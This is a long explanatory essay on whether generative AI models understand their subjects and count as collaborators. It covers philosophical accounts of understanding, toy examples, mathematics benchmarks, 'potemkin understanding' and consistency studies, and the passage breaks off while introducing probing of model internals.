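# Do Generative AI Models Understand, and Are They Collaborators? What the Evidence Supports

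## The claim and four meanings of "understand"

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images, code and other material after training on very large collections of examples. The best known are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people who use them for research, programming or writing say that the model understands the problem, and call it a collaborator, a teammate or a thought partner. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether these descriptions are true, and much of the disagreement is about what the words mean.

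Some versions of the claim are stronger than others. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Ding and Li (2026) claim both that generative AI understands and that it is a collaborator. They tell organisations to treat AI as "talent", partly because generative AI "can understand context". In *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Collaborative Thought Partner*, Wilson and Burleigh (2026) also endorse a "thought partnership", which they define as a reciprocal relationship in which people and AI systems jointly make sense of things and refine ideas. But they write that the systems "lack intentionality, moral accountability, and epistemic responsibility", and they warn readers against ascribing human qualities to them.

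*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) bases the word "teammate" on an experiment in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. The study tested whether AI provided the better work, expertise from another field and some of the social engagement that people usually get from a human teammate. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of two-person teams without it. This result concerns the benefits of having a teammate, and it would hold regardless of what the model understood.

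Developers use the same vocabulary. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. They suggest that Claude and its successors might solve old human problems by acting "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant". They use words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, since it learned from human text, and because they think some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging. Anthropic uses the document in training, so its human terms are partly a means of shaping the model and are not a report of findings. Other sources use such terms loosely. EDUCAUSE Review's *AI as a Thought Partner in Higher Education* describes AI as "an excellent tool" in the sentence below its title.

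The phrase "synthetic understanding" sometimes stands for what these systems are supposed to have, but it has no settled definition. Here it means understanding realised in a trained artefact. The philosopher John Haugeland drew a comparison with diamonds. A simulated diamond only looks like a diamond, while a synthetic diamond is a real one made by people. Synthetic understanding, if it exists, is real in the same way, though it need not resemble the human kind. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), asked whether it makes sense to see the behaviour of such systems as "a new, nonhuman form of understanding". Millière and Buckner, in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), observe that authors in different disciplines still use "understanding" and "reasoning" in different ways, and so risk talking past one another.

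Someone can understand a subject without collaborating on it, or collaborate with almost no understanding of it. An examiner may understand a candidate's subject perfectly and take no part in producing the answers. Mitchell and Krakauer mention AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, as a possible case of an "alien" form of intuition, but someone could accept that description and still deny that AlphaFold works *with* biologists. An assistant can help run a chemistry experiment, fetching the right flask and stopping the reaction on time, with almost no grasp of the chemistry, but needs some grasp of what the chemist is trying to do. So the two halves of the claim may require understanding different things, first the subject and then the other person's aims. How well a collaborator must understand those aims depends on the conditions for acting together, which philosophers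 usually state in terms of intentions and mutual responsiveness.

### How language models and agents work

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out useless, and training adjusts them without anyone writing the rules of the task into the network. A program gives the network an example, measures its error with a formula called the loss function, changes the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples.

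The examples are stretches of text, which the program first cuts into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the case of "unhappiness". A common method splits it into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next:

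P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Confident mistakes therefore produce the largest losses and change the weights the most. To write text, the program picks a likely next token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer sequence.

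Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector layer by layer, using an operation called attention to bring in information from the surrounding text. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may begin with features of both animals and sport. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal features. By the last layer, each vector reflects a good deal of context, and the network uses it to compute the probabilities for the next token.

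Developers call this first stage pretraining and use trillions of words from websites, books and other sources. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Posttraining makes the model more reliable at both. Developers first train it further on example prompts with good responses, then collect human judgements of its outputs and adjust it to favour the ones people prefer. Many recent models also learn, in another round of training, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from posttraining and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and more data.

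An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. A surrounding program gives the model a task and a list of available tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. When the model outputs a command in the specified format, the program runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop continues until the model outputs a final answer or the program reaches a limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent among its examples. The network inside an agent can be the same one that answers questions in a chat window, but in an agent the program acts on the network's outputs and returns the results to it.

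Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model cannot understand anything because it only predicts the next word. In their view, the argument leaves out posttraining, which optimises the model for things other than prediction, and wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann make the second point with an analogy from biology: evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet animals evolved to defend territory and form social bonds. They also object that critics often conclude a model lacks an ability altogether because it fails a task that people can do. That inference works only if an ability is all or nothing, and people's abilities differ by degree.

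These replies defeat an argument against understanding but offer no argument in favour of it. A simple objective can produce sophisticated processing, but this does not show that it did so in a particular model for a particular subject. To find out, one has to know what would count as understanding before examining the trained model.

### Four things people mean

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a paper by cognitive scientists, philosophers and computer scientists, begins with the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how it fits together. Understanding comes in degrees because one can see more or fewer of the connections. The paper gives every claim about machine understanding the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is the target, or what is understood. "Language models understand language" can be several different claims, depending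 on whether T is the meanings of words, English syntax or something else. The kind of understanding may also vary with the target, since understanding a programming language could be very different from understanding a person.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two core accounts of what "understand" means. On the ability account, to understand something is to perform well with it across a suitable range of cases, by predicting, solving problems, explaining, or answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. This account has a precedent in Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word can be identified with its use. On an extension of that view, someone understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different contexts, whatever may be going on in their head. It is hard to infer the ability from tests, because any test covers a finite number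 of cases and the ability is supposed to extend beyond them.

On the model account, understanding something means having the right internal structure, such as a representation of how its parts depend on one another. This fits the intuition that two systems could give the same answers but differ in understanding because they reach those answers differently. It is hard to say which internal properties count and to detect them reliably. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most people would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, which suggests that structure without ability is not enough.

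Either account can also require that the ability or internal structure came about through some connection with the target. Chen and colleagues call this requirement about causal history "etiology". They describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949". The training pictures and what the people who labelled them had in mind both show that the label is about strawberries. In a second example, an AI therapist has talked for months with a patient named Alex. It has never met Alex B., who is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Anyone who says that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. must appeal to history, because nothing else differs.

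The other possible requirement is conscious experience. Chen and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is. The mother means that the girl has not experienced love, not that she misunderstands the word. Chen and colleagues doubt that the experience itself constitutes the understanding, even in such cases. Perhaps a person can form the right internal representation of love only by experiencing it, and that representation constitutes the understanding. If so, the requirement about experience is a special case of the one about history. There is also no widely accepted way to measure experience, in machines or elsewhere, so a claim that depends on this requirement is hard to test.

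The four meanings of "understand" are ability, internal structure, causal history and experience, though strictly they are ingredients that an account of understanding can combine. An account can start from either ability or structure and add a requirement about history, experience, both or neither. That gives eight combinations, and hybrid accounts that demand both ability and structure add more. People seldom say which combination they have in mind. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has decoded features of anxiety from the system's internal layers, another has excellent test results, the third has studied its training and its dealings with patients, and the last has a theory of whether it can feel anxious. Each could be right about the evidence, and they could still disagree about whether the system understands anxiety.

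### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

A smaller example from the same work lets one follow the disagreement with numbers. Two systems predict how far an object has fallen after a given time. LOOK-UP contains a table of distances for a finite set of times, say whole seconds. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = 0.5 g t², where t is the time in seconds and g, the acceleration due to gravity, is about 9.8 metres per second squared. If air resistance is negligible, they give these answers:

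| Time | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| 2 s | 19.6 m | 19.6 m |
| 2.5 s | no entry | 30.6 m |
| 3 s | 44.1 m | 44.1 m |

At two seconds, both systems give the same output. At two and a half, EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, which is 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry to return. On the model account, the systems already differed at two seconds, because EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP only lists pairs of numbers. On the ability account, the difference appears once the test includes times that are missing from the table. Both accounts can therefore rank EQUATION higher, for different reasons.

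However, the ability account is easier to satisfy than this suggests. Suppose someone improves LOOK-UP by having it draw a straight line between neighbouring entries. For 2.5 seconds it would return 31.9 metres, about 1.2 metres too far. With an entry for every tenth of a second, the error would never exceed about 1.2 centimetres, and a test with ordinary measuring equipment might miss it. The improved system still contains no law of falling bodies, but its errors would be obvious only on questions outside its range, such as a time beyond the last entry or a fall on the Moon, where g is about 1.6. LOOK-UP would need a new table for the Moon, while EQUATION would need only one number changed. How well a performance test separates the two therefore depends heavily on which questions the tester asks.

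When air resistance is included, LOOK-UP has an advantage, because its entries are measurements of real falls and EQUATION's formula leaves air resistance out. Chen and colleagues imagine a test on which LOOK-UP gives the right distance for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. One scientist, Dr Benchmark, holds that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Another, Dr Decode, treats the scores as indirect evidence of whether a system captures the process that generates the data. On that view, EQUATION has the deeper understanding, although it got fewer answers right.

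The two scientists can agree on all the facts, including both scores and how each program works. They disagree about whether the score constitutes understanding or only indicates it, and running the same test again would not settle that. Most test results for language models have the same ambiguity. When a law student does well on the bar exam, people usually take the score as a sign of knowledge and skill that they have other reasons to expect in someone who has been through law school. A model with the same score has a different history and perhaps different skills, so the score may not indicate the same things.

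Dr Benchmark's verdict is not the strongest version of the ability account. A defender of that account can reply that 83% on a test made up largely of stored cases measures the wrong range, and that times missing from the table should count for more. The requirement about history also complicates the comparison. LOOK-UP's entries come from real falling objects, which connects it directly to the world, but they cover only how far things fall at the listed times under the measured conditions, so crediting it with an understanding of gravity would be too generous. Conscious experience doesn't help distinguish the two programs, since nobody supposes that either has any.

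A real language model is unlikely to be purely a table or purely a formula. Its billions of weights can hold both memorised facts that behave like table entries and procedures that behave like a formula, and it may use both to produce one answer. The two toy systems still help make questions about such a network precise.

### Which system, exactly

Anyone claiming that "S understands T" needs to define S as carefully as "understands." Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people talk about a system, and each has a counterpart in how people ordinarily talk about humans.

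| Level | What S refers to | A question about AI | A human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | An architecture or technique | Do transformer-based models understand language? | Do human beings, as a species, understand language? |
| Trained system | One particular trained model | Does GPT-4 understand English? | Do graduates of a certain language institute understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained model with tools or other help | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person guides it step by step? | Do graduates understand logic when they have pencil and paper? |
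| Distributed system | The model and its helper as one unit | Do GPT-4 and the person guiding it, together, understand logic problems? | Does the scientific community understand consciousness? |

Evidence at one level does not automatically apply to another. A failure by GPT-3.5 counts against that model but does not settle what a later model with a similar architecture can do. When an agent succeeds using a calculator and a search engine, the success is primarily evidence about the whole system, and anyone who wants to credit the network alone has to test it again without the tools. The boundaries are also not always visible from outside. Chen and colleagues note that a product sold as one model may route questions to several.

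The fourth level differs from the third by only a small change of wording, but the change matters a great deal for claims about collaboration. If a physics student uses LOOK-UP and works out the missing values by hand, the pair can answer correctly at 2.5 seconds, although LOOK-UP has not changed. On the fourth reading, the understanding belongs to the pair and need not reside in either member, so the pair's success does not show what the program understands or whether it was a partner in the work. Some defences of the "thought partner" are claims of this kind. Wilson and Burleigh rely on theories of distributed cognition, according to which thinking can be spread across people, tools and the documents they produce. Those theories can count a language model as part of the thinking, but they can count a notebook too, so they do not by themselves justify the word "partner".

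The claim that "generative AI can understand context" is too vague to test. It covers a whole class of systems, leaves "context" undefined, and doesn't specify whether understanding means performance, structure or something more. A modest, testable claim about ability would be that a named model, without tools, correctly identifies what a pronoun refers to in unfamiliar passages.

### Three camps

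Many writers decide whether to apply the word "understand" to AI before they choose an account of what it means. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, sort these writers into three camps. The "anthropomorphisers", among whom they count the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, apply words such as "understanding" to language models without apology. The "deflationists", among whom they place Noam Chomsky, Emily Bender and Gary Marcus, reject such words and prefer to speak of statistics, matrix multiplication or pattern-matching. The "indifferentists" think the question is idle because what matters is whether the model produces the outputs people want. Queloz and Beckmann remark that this position is more often practised than defended in print.

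The labels "anthropomorphiser" and "deflationist" describe attitudes to using words like "understand" for models, and people who share a label may differ on which of the four meanings they use. Two anthropomorphisers may agree that a model understands arithmetic while one means that it gets the sums right and the other that it contains a procedure for addition. A deflationist may deny that models understand because they lack experience, because they lack contact with the world, or because the deflationist sees their successes as retrieval from a very large table. Different evidence would count against each of these reasons.

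Queloz and Beckmann reject all three positions, but they take the question seriously for a practical reason. They describe a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case and receives an intriguing diagnosis. To decide how far to trust it, she needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are connected or is only repeating medical language. The model's record on earlier cases gives her limited guidance, because she consulted it about a case unlike those. From such cases they argue that people who depend on AI need some concept of understanding, whatever they call it.

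The indifferentist's position is reasonable for some kinds of work. Someone who only asks about whole seconds has no reason to care whether the answer comes from LOOK-UP or EQUATION, and in the imagined assessment would even do slightly better with LOOK-UP. The doctor's question is more like the one about two and a half seconds. She is worse off than LOOK-UP's user in one respect, because a language model that lacks the relevant knowledge may still produce a fluent answer where the table would have returned nothing.

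## Understanding as ability: what performance shows

The doctor would have a similar problem with a human colleague. She cannot inspect the colleague's brain, so she asks for the reasons behind the diagnosis and what a negative test result would change, and she notices whether the colleague corrects her when she misremembers a symptom. People, including teachers and examiners, generally judge that someone understands a subject when that person can explain it, apply it to unfamiliar cases, extend it to new results and correct mistakes about it. On the ability account, someone who can do all of this understands the subject.

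The account has much in its favour. It applies the same standard to people and machines, and it explains why people care about understanding, since the doctor wants a colleague who will get the next case right. And if a system could do everything a good chemist can do with chemistry, anyone who denied that it understood chemistry would have to say what was missing and why it mattered.

Mathematicians sometimes describe understanding as an ability. In *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that understanding a piece of mathematics means having made it "fit in your brain", to the point where you could work it out again from the underlying idea. If told that 131 times 137 is four million, Buzzard can reject the answer without a calculator because the product of two odd numbers is odd. The phrase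 "fit in your brain" suggests an internal structure, but the evidence for that structure is what Buzzard can do.

### Problems without a stored answer

A high score means little if the model saw the answers during training. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains two sets of mathematics problems that reduce this risk. One of them, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), contains 43 research-level problems, of which only two are public. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent several weeks on a small piece of research and condensed it into a question with a checkable answer. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement). It had also solved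 the one problem that no earlier model had solved.

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. The scoring is lenient in that a numerical shortcut earns the same credit as a derivation. A model can run Python code as it works, and it earns the point by submitting a function that returns the right answer. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

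Tier 4 also provides some evidence that models can correct experts. OpenAI's testing found more errors in FrontierMath than expected. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to screen the problems for possible errors, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. QbitAI reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The mathematicians made the final decisions, so it is unclear how much the models contributed to the corrections.

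Models cannot have memorised solutions to problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collected 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. By 29 October, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68, many through a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark (2026). The 3% may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money or time while translating it into Lean. Even so, the gap between 3% and 97.6% shows how much a claim about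 ability depends on the range of problems tested.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near a point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, different inputs close to that point give different outputs, so one can reverse the map there. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, no two inputs share an output, so one can reverse the whole map.

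Alpöge's counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z. With u standing for 1 + xy, the three outputs are:

- u³z + y²u(3u + 1)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires, but three different inputs give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The first is (0, 0, −1/4), where u is 1. The second is (1, −3/2, 13/2), where u is −1/2, so the first output number is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The third input is (−1, 3/2, 13/2). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the example with another proof-checking program, Isabelle.

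The counterexample is easy to check but very hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find it. For a typical map of this degree, more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant would all have to be zero, while each polynomial has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Claude could not have memorised the counterexample either, since nobody had published one. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from the same week, reports that when Claude was asked what mathematicians had believed before the discovery, it answered that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open.

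Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that current AI gives mathematicians the "how" without the "why". Mathematicians soon supplied much of the why. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three inputs give the same output. The hard part is showing that a suitable set of these inputs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. A person who found the map but could not explain it in this way would have extended the subject, but on the ability account would understand it less than someone who could do both. How much Claude could have explained cannot be judged from the formula alone.

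A success rate is also hard to infer from a discovery like this. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat cautions from a 2026 lecture by Tao. People announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the cost and the number of attempts, and outsiders cannot tell how far mathematicians steered the model. The counterexample shows that a model working with a mathematician can make such a discovery, but not how often or how independently.

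However, judgements about what models cannot do have quickly become outdated. In July Buzzard said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard also called machines "abysmal" at thinking of good mathematical questions. If that is still true, it is a real gap in understanding on the ability account, because people expect someone who understands a field to know what to ask.

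### Block's look-up table

Some philosophers think no performance could be enough to show understanding. Ned Block gave the best-known argument for this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wrote about intelligence, but his argument also applies to understanding.

Imagine programmers with unlimited time who write out every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. A machine stores them all. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and prints the next one. After the person's reply, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and it continues in this way until the hour is up. The argument runs:

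1. If understanding is an ability, then a machine that can respond sensibly to anything a person types in that hour understands the conversation.
2. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing, so a table of all the sensible ones is possible in principle.
3. A machine with this table would respond sensibly to anything the person typed.
4. The machine only matches text and copies out the next line, so it understands nothing. Any understanding belonged to the programmers.
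5. Therefore understanding is not just the ability to respond sensibly.

A defender of the ability account can reject the fourth premise and say that the machine does understand, but few people find this attractive. A more common reply is that the table is too big to exist. Suppose only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation. There would then be 10¹⁰⁰ different passages a hundred tokens long, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The definition still fails, because an imaginary case can refute a claim about what understanding *is* even if nobody could build the machine. But the table's impossible size does mean that performance can still be good evidence of understanding in systems that could physically exist.

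The recent mathematical results support a better reply, at least for real models, which is that they did not produce these answers by retrieving stored replies. A table returns only what the people who compiled it put in. To include the Jacobian counterexample, they would have had to know it already, and nobody did before July 2026. The same is true of the solutions to the Erdős problems that models have solved.

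A sceptic can still argue that models do something between looking up answers in a table and understanding, like the improved LOOK-UP that draws straight lines between its entries. Models might, for example, recombine known techniques without grasping them. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, that even a famous problem may fall to a small change in a known method, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. But this is also true of human solutions, and mathematicians who solve a problem by combining old methods in a new way usually get credit for understanding those methods. The sceptic therefore has to say what the model's way of recombining techniques lacks, which probably requires evidence from inside the network.

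### Potemkin understanding

Another objection is that performance is good evidence of understanding in people but may not be in models. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, begin by explaining why exams work. An examiner can't ask every possible question about a concept, but a few are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, and asking them for a definition will expose it.

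Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions for which f* is the only member of F_h that gets every answer right. A person who passes a keystone must therefore have the correct interpretation. A model, however, might have an interpretation outside F_h that agrees with f* on the keystone but is wrong elsewhere. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin story. An exam designed for people is therefore a valid test of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do.

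To look for such cases, they tested seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Models that had given a correct definition then had to use the concept in three ways:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
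| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generate an example that meets given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification rate is on a different scale, where 1 means no better than chance. Guessing gives the wrong answer half the time, so a rate of 0.55 means that 27.5% of answers were wrong. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when completing a poem, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

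A second experiment tested whether the models were consistently wrong about a concept or inconsistent. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. The average inconsistency score was 0.22, where 1 means chance, with GPT-4o at 0.64 and o3-mini at 0.03. DeepSeek-R1 was also highly consistent, at 0.04, but it still failed about half of the editing tasks in the first experiment.

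These models are now old, and their failure rates are no guide to those of current models. Another weakness is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, though they gave examples of errors that they thought no person who understood the concept would make. They did answer the objection that giving a definition is too easy a test of understanding. When they required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, performance on further questions improved only modestly.

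A deeper problem is that the definition treats a person's answers as a fixed function, so a single wrong answer means that f differs from f*. A poet who knows what a haiku is but once miscounts a syllable would fail by that standard. Because the framework doesn't allow for slips, it cannot distinguish a model that has the wrong concept from one that has the right concept but applies it badly.

### Humanity's First Exam

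Newer models do far better on questions that used to expose this kind of failing. SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions, was designed so that people without specialist knowledge would outperform the best models. Its nine human participants averaged 83.7%. A statement on its web page that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models for a related weakness, occasional failure at tasks that ought to be easy. Their 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, wording or layout but not the task. In one prompt, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.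 Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail at ordinary easy questions.

Their main measure of consistency is strict. They ran each model six times on every prompt. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Six right answers give 1, five give 5/15 or one third, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. To score a family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the values for its four prompts, and they then average over all the families. The result estimates how often a model gets sixteen answers out of sixteen right, with four tries at each of four prompts. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 cuts its score to a third.

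The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure. Some of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all four prompts right with one try at each is 0.97⁴, or about 0.89. For sixteen tries, it is 0.97¹⁶, or about 0.61. The observed 85.8% is far above 61%, so the errors are not independent. They are concentrated on a few prompts, and most families have none.

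The scores of individual models show this more clearly:

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All sixteen in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Three extra tries per prompt raise GPT-6.2 Astra's score by a tenth of a percentage point. If its errors were random, four tries would nearly always include a right answer, but it fails the same few prompts almost every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gains about 15 points from the extra tries, so many of its errors are on prompts it sometimes gets right.

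### Slips, blind spots and missing abilities

Linguists have long distinguished what a speaker knows from how well they use it on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky called these competence and performance, and performance also depends on memory, attention and distraction. Someone who loses the thread of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The people who tried the questions for Kelly and colleagues made similar slips. They answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, even though a question could only enter the set if at least three of four people had solved it. A reviewer attributed every miss to human error rather than the wording of the question. On one rejected question, which asked for the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left out a letter or added one, though they presumably knew what a capital letter was.

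Many of the models' errors look similar. Extra step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score on mathematical and symbolic tasks from 55.1% to 97.5%, so the model presumably already had the relevant ability. Small models sometimes derived the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one. When one of the twelve best models failed on one prompt in a family of four, it usually solved the other three on all six runs, which would be strange if it could not do that kind of task.

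Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the underlying capability. Part of their evidence is that the best models got at least one answer right in sixteen tries in almost every family. This is weak evidence, because someone guessing among four options would do the same about 99% of the time. The families in which models solved three prompts on every run are much stronger evidence.

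Tiredness and distraction do not account for the visual errors, though. A tired person's mistakes are more scattered than these, and they become rarer after a rest. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. On visual tasks, the same increase in reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Different models also tended to fail on the same pictures and puzzles. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused hardly any trouble.

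Optical illusions are a closer human parallel. Most people see certain pairs of equal lines as unequal, even when they look again, although they understand what length is. Similarly, a model that miscounts overlapping keys may have no trouble counting but get poor information from the image. These errors are strong evidence against the claim that current models can reliably see what is in a picture, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they understand numbers.

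Another group of errors, 8% of the wrong answers, is harder to excuse because the model either gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle when a crucial detail had been changed, or accepted a false premise. LOOK-UP would make the same kind of error if it returned the nearest entry when a question was not in its table. People also make these errors when they read carelessly. But if a model kept making them after several tries and with plenty of room to reason, that would be good evidence that it had learned the answer to the puzzle and not how the puzzle works.

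The human and machine results also bear on the condition that Mancoridis and colleagues set for exams. Across 19 types of question, the ones that people found easier tended to be harder for models (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, where models are weak. Because the models' errors do not follow the human pattern, a test that relies on that pattern is weaker evidence for a model than for a person. Users can safely infer a person's other abilities from such a test, since human abilities tend to occur in familiar combinations, but they will sometimes be wrong if they do the same with models.

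This is no reason to discount success at the task itself. People could check that three inputs share an output without assuming that Claude makes human mistakes. Mathematicians can also tolerate a model that often fails, because a proof checker will reject the failed attempts and one success in sixteen may be enough. The doctor with the perplexing case has no such checker, so she needs a model that is right about her patient on a single try and would still have been right if she had described the symptoms in a different order.

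## Understanding as an internal model of the subject

LOOK-UP and EQUATION give the same answer at two seconds, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to look inside them. This is also the right method on the model account, because that account requires an internal model, a structure that mirrors the subject and that the system uses to produce its answers. A language model is harder to inspect than either toy program because training set its billions of weights with no record of what they do. It is still easier to inspect than a brain, since researchers can record every number the network computes, change any of them, and run the network again on the same text.

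### Probes and interventions

A layer's activations are the numbers it computes for each token. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to read some fact from the activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies the activation vector h by a table of weights W to get a score for each possible answer, then picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit W on examples with known answers and test it on new ones. If the probe does well, the network contains the information in a form that is easy to extract.

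The network may still do nothing with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) offers the comparison of a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it. To find out whether the information matters, researchers intervene. They subtract the direction in the vector that stands for the present value of some variable, add the direction for a different value, and let the remaining layers run:

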